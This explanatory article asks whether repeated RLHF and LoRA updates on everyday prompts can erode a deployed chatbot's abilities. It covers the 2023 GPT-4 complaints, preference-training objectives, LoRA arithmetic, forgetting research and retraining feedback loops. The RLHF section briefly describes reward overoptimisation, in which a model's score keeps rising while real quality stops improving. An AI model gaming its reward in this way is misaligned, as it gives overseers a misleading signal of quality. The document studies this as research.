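# Can RLHF and repeated LoRA updates on everyday user prompts make a deployed language model less capable?

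## The hypothesis and the training methods behind it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can keep training a model after releasing it as a chatbot and put the new weights into the same product under the same name. Users may have no way to tell that anything changed.

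Some users suspect that this later training makes chatbots worse. The most specific version of the suspicion is that developers keep applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to ordinary users' requests, most of which are undemanding, and that this slowly makes the model worse at harder work. RLHF trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. LoRA adjusts a model with few computing resources by training a small correction to its weights.

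The suspicion bundles together five claims:

1. Developers update their deployed models often.
2. The updates are preference training, meaning training on judgments of which response is better, and developers carry it out with LoRA.
3. The prompts in that training are mostly simple.
4. Each update costs the model some general capability, meaning its performance across tasks that the update did not target, such as mathematics, coding, reading and reasoning.
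5. The costs add up from one update to the next.

Claims 1 to 3 are about what companies do, so outsiders rely largely on company disclosures to check them. Researchers can test claims 4 and 5, which are about what training does to a network, on openly available models. The full hypothesis requires all five claims, but a single badly judged update could leave users with a worse model even if damage did not accumulate across updates.

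### A guess from a forum

The hypothesis circulates as speculation among users and has no canonical paper behind it. A good early example comes from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, at the end of May 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, about ten weeks earlier. In a post titled *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a user called behnamoh complained that GPT-4 had become faster but wrote buggier code and shallower answers. One of the hundreds of replies, from a user called alecco, contains nearly the whole hypothesis. Alecco suspected that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were overdoing RLHF with LoRA, and wrote, "Most of people's prompts are stupid stuff. So it becomes stupider." Alecco assumed "daily/weekly" fine-tuning and recommended going back to a good older snapshot of the model.

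Alecco's only argument for the LoRA part was that the technique came from Microsoft, which might therefore be tempted to overuse it. Alecco ended the comment by conceding that "this is all guesswork". Others in the thread blamed safety training, a cheaper compressed model or new hidden instructions, and a few thought the early users had just been lucky. The general idea also circulated outside the thread. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, an article in the newsletter The Batch that summer, listed several rumours, including one that user feedback had disrupted the model.

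OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was declining. In May one of its employees, Logan Kilpatrick, said that OpenAI had not changed the underlying models without announcing it. *Has OpenAI Nerfed GPT-4* (2023), a blog post by a regular user, pointed out that his assurance covered the API, which programmers use to call the model, whereas most complaints concerned ChatGPT. The blogger suspected that OpenAI had altered the software around the model, not the model itself, for instance by changing how much of a conversation the model received. Such a change could produce every problem described in the thread without any training.

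In July OpenAI's vice president of product, Peter Welinder, said more bluntly, "we make each new version smarter than the previous one," as Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Vice President Denies They’re Making ChatGPT Stupider*. Welinder hypothesized that people who use a model heavily start to notice faults they had missed. A week later, OpenAI staff added that most metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

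These denials do not address most of the hypothesis. Welinder's wording implies that OpenAI was releasing new versions, and neither denial described how the company trained them.

### From predicting text to pleasing people

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It gains most of its knowledge and skill at this stage. The result is a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion weights. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments instead.

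In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. Developers now often use millions of examples, many of them machine-written.

Imitation teaches a model what an acceptable response looks like, but not which of two acceptable responses is better. RLHF adds that information in three steps.

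The developer first collects comparisons of responses. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of responses.

The developer then trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to human choices. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

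1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two responses have equal scores, each should be preferred half the time. A one-point lead means that the higher-scoring response should be preferred in about 73 percent of judgments, and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The fit cannot be very close, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

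In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm in early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The score is not the only thing that training maximises. The full objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

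average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. To estimate it, one takes responses that π has written, computes for each the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and averages. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of moving away, so a developer who raises β gets a more cautious update and gives up some reward.

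The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of responses it learned from. A language model that strays too far from them can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, also records a looser observation among practitioners that "overdoing" RLHF, the verb alecco used, can result in worse models. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model's answers varied when training would otherwise drive them towards a few high-scoring ones.

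The objective averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, which bears directly on claim 3, about simple prompts. If the training set contains no long proofs, nothing in the formula directly limits how the model's handling of long proofs may change. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their prompts from those that customers had typed into a trial page for earlier models. Contractors labeled about 46 percent as requests for open-ended writing, 11 percent as brainstorming and 8 percent as chat. More than 96 percent of the data was in English, and code made up a tiny share. These figures show that real requests can leave large areas of a model's ability almost without coverage, though the prompts weren't necessarily easy, since a good short story is hard to write.

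Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The aim is to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. DPO is meant to optimise the same KL-penalised objective, and β has the same role.

### What LoRA changes in a model

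Either kind of preference training can adjust all of a model's weights, an approach that goes by the name of full fine-tuning, or it can adjust a small correction to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, proposed the best-known correction. A language model keeps most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

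W + BA.

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 in total, about 0.8 percent of the original count. At the start B consists entirely of zeros. The product BA is therefore zero too, and the model begins its training exactly as it was. (In practice a constant factor scales the correction, which works much like the learning rate.)

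LoRA saves a lot of memory and storage. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file required for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using a rank of 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred versions of the model would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes with full fine-tuning. This would appeal to a developer that wanted to update a model every week. LoRA can also be used for preference training. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), at Google, studied RLHF with LoRA as a way to reduce the resources it requires. The combination in claim 2 is therefore a real method, but this is little evidence that any company applies it to its main chatbot.

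A large enough LoRA update could ruin an ability the model had before, even though A and B together contain only 0.8 percent as many numbers as W, and W stays frozen. The product BA is a full matrix of 16,777,216 entries, all of which can be nonzero. Its low rank restricts the change to at most 16 independent directions but doesn't limit its size. Freezing W doesn't protect the model's earlier abilities, because users talk to a model that runs on the sum of W and BA.

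Freezing W makes the update reversible. Hu and colleagues note that a developer can merge the correction into W for deployment, with no loss of speed, and can later recover the original by subtracting BA. Users therefore cannot detect a merged update from response times.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Neural networks tend to lose earlier abilities when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes this to interference, in which changes that improve performance on the new task disturb the internal representations that old tasks relied on. The same weights serve many tasks, and the training objective for one does not include preserving performance on the others.

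*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning on nutrition data, the rate at which Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B acknowledged that a query was not about food fell from 99.6 to 10.7 percent. In another experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the share of correct answers from 40.6 to 65.0 percent, but the model stopped obeying requests about format. For example, when told to write only in lower case, it solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R. Both cases illustrate forgetting, but they involve narrow supervised training, which is harsher than the varied preference training that the hypothesis concerns, so they are weak evidence of how much forgetting to expect there.

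Not every update causes forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that forgetting comes from drift in how the model handles its pretraining text, and that a developer can greatly reduce it by mixing such text with the new training data. Most of the experiments used very small models, with 46 million weights or fewer.

An alignment tax is the general capability a model loses during further training meant to make it behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for the lower scores they saw on several public tests of reading, common sense and translation after RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) treat the tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting and measure it by giving the same tests to a model before and after RLHF.

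Aligning a model before release may make it less capable (the "alignment tax"), but users never had the unaligned version, so that loss cannot explain a decline they notice three months later. Testing the hypothesis therefore means comparing one deployed version with the next. *HyperRepair* (2026), a paper on restoring abilities after fine-tuning, cites evidence that total scores can hide gains on some questions and losses on others, so even an unchanged average between deployed versions does not prove that the model performs as well as before on every task.

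### Lost abilities and unused ones

A model may score lower after an update because the network no longer contains what the task requires, or because it still does but responds to the prompt in some other way, as GPT-3 did with the frog. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this distinction in 2023, in response to a study that had found large changes in GPT-4's answers within three months. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* reports their view that a model's capability is what it can do given the right prompt, that its behaviour is how it responds to a particular prompt, and that fine-tuning mainly shapes behaviour.

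Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained models on one task after another, using an artificial dataset that let them control what the models knew. They argue that a drop in score often reflects a decline in "task alignment", roughly how well the model applies its knowledge to the task at hand, rather than a loss of knowledge. They call this spurious forgetting, and found that the first few steps of training on a new task can be enough to cause it.

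Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that when a model trains on new facts, its recall of old facts can collapse, then recover while training continues on the new facts alone, and only afterwards decay for good. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. They explain the pattern as two overlapping processes, a reversible loss of access that affects many facts together and a slow erosion of individual facts. They call only the erosion "catastrophic". Most authors use the word for any loss of earlier abilities, so "catastrophic forgetting" in other papers may refer to a reversible loss.

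The simplest way to find out which kind of loss has occurred is to improve the prompt by stating the task more explicitly, asking for the working as well as the answer, or specifying the format. Another is few-shot prompting, which places a handful of solved examples before the question. If the old score returns, the model still had the ability. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 received a few-shot prompt that two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for, so part of GPT-3's apparent inferiority came from how it was prompted.

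A deeper test is to briefly fine-tune the weakened model on a small number of examples from the old task and measure how fast its performance returns. Very quick recovery suggests that the knowledge had survived, but the retraining might simply have taught the task again. A sound experiment therefore tests the model on questions that the retraining did not cover and gives the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the ability.

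Success in any of these tests is more informative than failure. If a prompt restores an ability, that proves the ability was present, but if ten prompts fail, an eleventh might still work.

A changed habit and a lost ability can both give a user worse answers to the same request, but they have different remedies. A user can often work around a changed habit with a different prompt, while a lost ability has to be restored by training or by returning to older weights. The distinction also affects whether a test result is evidence for claim 4, which concerns capability. A model that has become terse or refuses more often could fail a mathematics test without having lost any mathematical ability.

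### Carrying on from the last version, or starting again

Claim 5, that the costs add up, depends on where each update begins. Under cumulative updating, a developer trains each new version from the last deployed one. With LoRA, the weights after n rounds would be

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ,

and any damage from an early round stays in the sum unless a later round happens to undo it. The low rank of each correction gives less and less protection as the rounds accumulate. With rank 16 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, 256 rounds could in principle produce a change of full rank, with no restriction left on its pattern.

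Under restarting, a developer builds every version from the same earlier base model, so the weights after n rounds are W + BₙAₙ. This discards the old correction along with the damage it did. LoRA, the technique that alecco blamed, makes restarting easy because it leaves W intact, so the developer has to do almost nothing beyond training the new correction.

Suppose, for illustration, that each weekly update lowered the model's current score by 1 percent. After a year, the model would retain about 59 percent of its original score if each update built on the last, but 99 percent if each update started again from the original model. Real losses might level off instead of compounding, or later training might repair some of them. Only experiments with repeated rounds of updates can show whether this happens.

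Research offers some precedent for repeating this training. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the collection of comparisons, the reward model training and the reinforcement learning "continuously", each time gathering data on the current best model. Within a single project, Lin and colleagues had a model write several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the responses that the reward model scored highest, and then repeated the process with the resulting model. Hou and colleagues warn that deployed models go through successive revisions, each of which risks eroding what earlier rounds established. A company's successive releases may or may not follow this pattern.

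The effect of the KL penalty also depends on which model the developer uses as the reference. If the reference is reset to the last deployed version each round, the penalty limits how far the model moves in that round, but its total distance from the original can keep growing. If the original remains the reference, the penalty pulls every version back towards it, even when each round starts from the previous round's weights.

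Alecco's proposed fix, returning to an older snapshot, makes most sense if OpenAI had been updating the model cumulatively. Starting afresh for each version would not guarantee that a model never declined. A developer could still train the ninth version on poorer data than the eighth, or train it for too long, and users would notice. But the next version need not inherit the damage from that round.

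## How small updates could damage abilities they do not train

Claim 4 is true only if an update trained on easy prompts changes how the model handles hard ones. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for both, so an update that improves a birthday poem may also alter a proof.

A model with two weights can show the effect. It represents each prompt as two numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get an output. Suppose an easy prompt has the features (1, 0) and a hard prompt has the features (0.6, 0.8). Training on the easy prompt moves the weights by (0.5, 0), which raises the easy prompt's output by 0.5. The hard prompt's output also rises, by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3, although the model never trained on it. Its output rises 60 percent as much because the overlap between the two sets of features, the sum of their products,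 is 0.6.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived a formula for the reinforcement learning case. Leaving out a sum over the words of each response, one training step changes the model's log-probabilities on a prompt x by about

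η × average over training prompts xᵢ of [r × K(x, xᵢ) × d],

where η is the learning rate, r is the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, and d is a push towards the words that the model has just sampled. K measures how closely the model's handling of x is tied to its handling of xᵢ. Part of K is the overlap of the two prompts' features, as in the example with two weights. The rest comes from changes to the features themselves, which a simple linear model leaves out.

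An overlap of 0.6 is realistic. Tomihari measured the overlap among 500 prompts from a public collection of chat-style requests, after scaling all feature lists to the same length. The average was 0.606 in the small open model Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. Those averages cover all kinds of prompt pairs, so they do not show how much easy prompts overlap with hard ones.

### When the side effect does harm

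If the hard prompt's output was too low, the 0.3 shift from training on the easy prompt improved it. Training on one prompt harms the other only if the two overlap and need different changes.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model that learns one task perfectly and then another. Each update moves the weights the shortest distance that makes the new task's outputs correct. Suppose the correct output is 0 for the hard prompt above and 0.8 for the easy one. A model with both weights at zero already gets the hard prompt right. Training on the easy prompt moves the weights to (0.8, 0), which fixes the easy prompt but gives 0.48 on the hard one. The weights (0.8, −0.6) would get both right, but the second weight doesn't affect the easy prompt's output, so training on that prompt alone leaves it at zero.

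By this rule, two prompts with an overlap of c can produce an error of up to c × √(1 − c²), if the weights that solve both have a length of 1. The error is zero when the prompts have nothing in common. It is also zero when they are identical, because the model then already knows the answer. It peaks at an overlap of about 0.71. Evron and colleagues also found that moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting when the model sees each task once. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) found that this holds for models with far more weights than the data require, but that in models with barely enough weights, forgetting increases as the tasks become less alike.

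Forgetting also depends on the order of the training data. Evron and colleagues proved that some long sequences of new tasks cause nearly total forgetting, but that cycling through a fixed set of tasks eventually reduces forgetting to zero, provided that some set of weights solves them all. A developer that includes some hard prompts in every update is closer to the cyclic case than one that trains only on whatever users asked that week, which has no such guarantee.

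Small shifts in a language model's output probabilities often don't change its answers. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) tracked a margin for each fact that a model knew, defined as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model gets the fact wrong only once this margin falls below zero. If the margin starts at 1 and every update lowers it by 0.15, the model still answers correctly after six updates but fails after the seventh. Users could then see a sudden failure after a series of updates that each looked harmless.

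Su and Zhang also found that linear calculations are a poor guide to when this happens. Their calculations predicted the effects of small weight changes almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 across models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, but five predictions of forgetting that they had registered in advance failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the calculation. The two-weight example therefore shows that interference can happen, but not how much of it a real update causes.

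### What the KL penalty leaves uncovered

Training computes the KL penalty only on its own prompts, so in the two-weight example the penalty would apply to the easy prompt's shift of 0.5 but not to the hard prompt's shift of 0.3. A weight change of (0, 0.5) would incur no penalty because it doesn't change the easy prompt's output, but it would move the hard prompt's output by 0.4.

The penalty still gives the hard prompt some indirect protection. If a higher β halves the easy prompt's shift to 0.25, the side effect also halves, to 0.15. This may partly explain why Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, could predict forgetting on old tasks from KL divergence measured only on the new one. A developer can also extend the penalty to other text. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that a KL constraint on replayed pretraining-style text prevented forgetting better than ordinary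 training on the same text.

Developers have a reason to loosen the penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the reference model is imperfect, penalising every departure from it prevents the trained model from becoming as accurate as it could be. The paper proposes applying the penalty only to correct responses, so that training can still correct the model's mistakes.

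A small calculation shows how quickly drift can build up if the developer resets the reference at each release. Suppose a model's output on some prompt is a single number drawn from a Gaussian bell curve with a variance of 1, and training shifts the centre of the curve by m. The KL divergence from the original is then m²/2. The divergence is zero when nothing has moved and can never be negative, so it starts out flat, like the bottom of a bowl, and grows with the square of the shift. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same kind of approximation to relate changes in a language model's weights to changes in its outputs.

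A shift of 0.1 produces a KL of 0.005. Twenty such shifts in the same direction add up to a shift of 2, which produces a KL of 2 from the original, or 400 times as much. But if the developer resets the reference at each release, the penalties along the way total only 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. Each release looks like a small change. The first raises the share of outputs above 0.1 from 46 to 50 percent. After twenty, half of all outputs lie above 2, compared with about 2 percent originally.

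Keeping the original model as the reference prevents the shift from accumulating over rounds. Suppose the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of shift and β is 1. Training then maximises 0.1m − m²/2, where m is the shift from the reference, and the maximum is at m = 0.1. With a fixed reference, every round has the same maximum, so the model stays at 0.1. If the reference moves to each new release, every round adds another 0.1. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* points out that the penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the best model is close to the reference. Resetting the reference centres that prior on the latest release, so the objective no longer penalises distance from the original model.

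The drift might still be limited if the reward stops rising once the model has fully adopted the style that raters like, or if later rounds undo earlier ones. If each of the twenty shifts were equally likely to go up or down, the expected KL divergence from the original model would be 0.1, no more than the sum of the divergences from the individual shifts.

Experiments suggest that total distance matters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models trained for safety and then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems with many different settings. Their helpfulness scores nearly collapsed at a KL of around 0.3 per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). If language models behaved like the bell curve, eight releases that each moved the model by a KL of 0.005 per token in the same direction would pass that point. But the bell curve is a crude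 stand-in for a language model, because it has one peak and a model usually has many good ways to answer. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that in simulations with a single peak, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, but with several peaks reinforcement learning was more robust.

### Many small LoRA updates

If a developer merges fifty rank-16 updates into the same matrix, the total change can reach rank 800, because each update may use 16 new directions. That is about a fifth of the directions in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

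A high rank does not imply a large change, though. If every update has size 1, fifty identical updates produce a total change of size 50, and its rank is still only 16. Fifty independent random updates reach rank 800, but they mostly cancel out, so their total size is only about √50, or 7.

The updates in the hypothesis would fall between these cases. A company's raters probably want similar things from month to month, so successive updates should have something in common. If the average correlation between any two updates were only 0.1, the total size after fifty would be √(50 + 50 × 49 × 0.1), or about 17, more than double the total for uncorrelated updates.

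Whether a change affects an ability also depends on the change's direction. A random change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically has an overlap of only about 1/4,096 with any particular direction, such as the one that would most quickly ruin the model's algebra. Similarly, when Su and Zhang nudged their models in random low-rank directions, the effect on the models' answers was smaller than the numerical noise in the computation. Random drift is therefore unlikely to cause decline. The risk comes from updates that repeatedly push the weights in a direction that some untrained ability depends on.

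Neither the rank nor the size of a weight change is a good measure of damage by itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found that every training method they compared produced full-rank weight changes, including methods that caused little forgetting, and that the size of the change predicted forgetting poorly. Their experiments did not use merged LoRA updates, so the arithmetic here describes what such updates could do. A later section covers measured damage.

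### Why easy prompts might have no effect

Alecco's comment assumed that simple prompts make a model simpler. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, they may hardly change it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer receives an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

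and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

Suppose the model answers an easy arithmetic question eight times, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1. If all eight are correct, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient, or direction in which to change the weights. (Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) If one answer is wrong, its advantage is about −2.6, and each of the seven correct answers has an advantage of about +0.4.

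If a model answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time, all eight answers in a group will be right about 92 percent of the time. If it is right only half the time, all eight answers earn the same reward in fewer than 1 percent of groups. A training set full of easy questions would therefore waste a lot of computing, and most of the learning would come from the few questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. Tomihari cites related theoretical and experimental work showing that gradients can vanish when rewards vary little.

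This argument is strong when a program checks the answers and awards 1 or 0, but much weaker for RLHF, where a reward model scores each answer on a continuous scale. Eight correct answers to the arithmetic question will differ in length, tone and layout, so they will rarely get identical scores. The formula can also magnify trivial differences. If four answers score 2.00 and four score 2.01, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 4. A slightly higher score for using bullet points could therefore change the weights as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

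Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B on ordinary requests using GRPO, with eight answers per prompt, a learned reward model and a KL penalty. The average reward rose, but the model's answers to the same prompt became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model's advantage over the original shrank when each could write many answers and keep the best, so part of the gain came from favoring answers that the original could already produce. Tomihari did not sort the prompts by difficulty.

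When every answer to an easy prompt is correct, the learned reward's scores can only reflect other qualities. Training on easy prompts is therefore likely to teach the model a habit, which could spread to hard prompts through the shared weights. For example, if raters prefer brief replies to simple questions, the model might start leaving out its working on difficult ones, where writing out the steps helps it reach the right answer.

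DPO has no such zero-advantage case, because every training pair has a winner, even if both responses are equally correct. Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect" when DPO trains on responses that the current model did not write. If this training goes on too long, even the preferred responses become less likely.

### Retraining on what users ask for

A product could also get worse because its users' behaviour distorts the training data. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of an AI system whose developer keeps retraining it on its interactions with users. In this setup, users adapt their behaviour to get the best results from the current system, and their prompts reveal only part of what they want. The retraining is greedy, meaning it optimises for the data already collected and never tries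 uncertain responses to learn from them.

The users and the AI system want the same outcome in this model, so any failure comes from the process and not from a conflict of interests. Banihashem and colleagues found that in every version of the problem, there is some positive probability that the process settles on an outcome worse than the best available one. In some versions, which are not just rare special cases, the system can end up strictly worse than it was at the start.

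For example, a chatbot might be bad at analysing long contracts, so lawyers stop asking it to and use it only to polish emails. The next training set would then contain thousands of emails and almost no contracts. Retraining would make the chatbot better at emails, which would confirm the lawyers' view of what it is good for. Even if the chatbot could learn to analyse contracts well, the data would contain no sign that anybody wanted it to.

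Restarting from the original base model would not fix this, because each new version would still learn from collected data that earlier versions had helped to shape. Damage could therefore carry over between releases even without cumulative updates, although claim 5 is easy to read as ruling this out.

Other theoretical work describes when such feedback does harm. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proves that when users choose among competing systems, systems trained on the users they attract can end up performing arbitrarily badly for the population as a whole, even when a good model exists. A greedy learner, which repeatedly chooses whichever option looks best so far, can still succeed in the long run. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies the exact condition for this, which depends on how much the results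 of the learner's choices reveal about the alternatives. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that simple retraining can give inferior results when the data change in response to the deployed model. Adding regularisation, a penalty that restrains each retraining, corrects the problem in the cases it analyses.

All four results are about simplified models, and none estimates how likely a commercial chatbot is to decline. But Banihashem and colleagues' model does describe how ordinary use could make a product worse without LoRA or forgetting.

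### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms lead to different predictions, which experiments and measurements of deployed models can check.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interference through shared weights | Training on easy prompts changes answers to hard prompts, most harmfully where the two overlap but need different changes | Answers to easy prompts change substantially while performance on hard tasks stays the same |
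| KL penalty limited to training prompts | Adding hard prompts to the penalty reduces the damage to hard tasks | Adding them makes no difference |
| Resetting the reference at each release | KL divergence from the original grows faster than the sum of the separate rounds' costs | The divergence levels off, or stays close to that sum |
| LoRA updates that push the same way | The total weight change grows in proportion to the number of updates, and scores fall with it | The total grows only with the square root of the number, or scores hold steady as it grows |
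| Zero advantage on easy prompts | Prompts that the model always answers correctly hardly change it when a program checks the answers | Training on such prompts alone changes the model substantially |
| Learned reward for style or length | Style shifts and answers become more alike, and a better prompt restores most of any lost score | Style stays the same, or scores on hard tasks fall and neither better prompts nor brief retraining restores them |
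| Greedy retraining on user interactions | Users' requests become narrower, and quality falls even when each version starts from the same base model | Restarting from the base model restores quality although the developer trains on the same user data |

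## Experiments with a single round of preference training

The most direct test of claim 4 is to measure a model's abilities before and after one round of preference training. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2021. Some found small gains and others severe losses, depending mainly on the training data, how much the training changed the model, and what the developer did to protect other abilities.

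### Early results, 2021 to 2023

The first studies used models far weaker than current ones. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for an alignment tax in the AI company Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion weights. They put sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request, and also trained models to behave the same way without those conversations. The large models lost no significant performance. But prompting doesn't change a model's weights, and Lin and colleagues contrast this result with the more usual case, in which RLHF can change the whole model.

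The losses that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT did come from RLHF. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. To repair the damage, they kept training on some of GPT-3's pretraining text during the reinforcement learning. The objective became

KL-penalised reward + γ × average log-probability of the pretraining text,

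where γ sets how much the second part counts. The extra term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, so it covers material that never appears among customers' requests. It reduced the losses on all of these tests and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried simply raising β, the price of moving away from the reference model. That cost a lot of reward and never fully restored the reading scores, as one would expect if a penalty on the training prompts gives other abilities only indirect protection.

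Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, found that whether RLHF made a model less capable depended on the model's size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they applied RLHF to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion weights. The small models got worse at a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion weights improved when the prompt included no solved examples, and did about as well as before when it included a few.

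OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after, so RLHF did not make the original GPT-4 worse at these exams overall. This is weak evidence about harder work, because multiple-choice questions don't require long answers.

### A tax that grew with the reward

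To study the tax in more detail, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on shared ChatGPT conversations until it could follow instructions. They then applied RLHF and measured the change from that point, so the comparison excluded any effects of the earlier fine-tuning. The RLHF prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which includes many everyday requests for help.

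Their main method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which repeatedly trains a model on its own highest-scoring responses. A full run had ten iterations, each with 2,048 prompts and 32 responses per prompt.

As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell throughout, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell. Across the training stages and protective methods that Lin and colleagues plotted, translation scores ranged from roughly 5 to 30 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. Reading scores ranged from about 11 to 18 on F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Commonsense accuracy stayed between about 53.8 and 55.2 percent.

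The scoring may explain part of this difference. The commonsense tests are multiple choice, whereas F1 and BLEU penalise extra words. If the correct answer is "1912" and the model replies "It happened in 1912", only one of its four words matches, so its F1 score is 40 instead of 100. A model that learned to answer in full sentences would appear to read less well. The scores alone cannot show how much of the decline came from this change in answer style and how much from lost ability.

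Lin and colleagues' best remedy was to average the weights from before and after RLHF. If θ₀ stands for the old weights and θ for the new ones, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the old model returns, and at 1 the new one remains unchanged. For a LoRA update, the formula reduces to W + αBA, so a developer could turn an update down after training by shrinking the correction.

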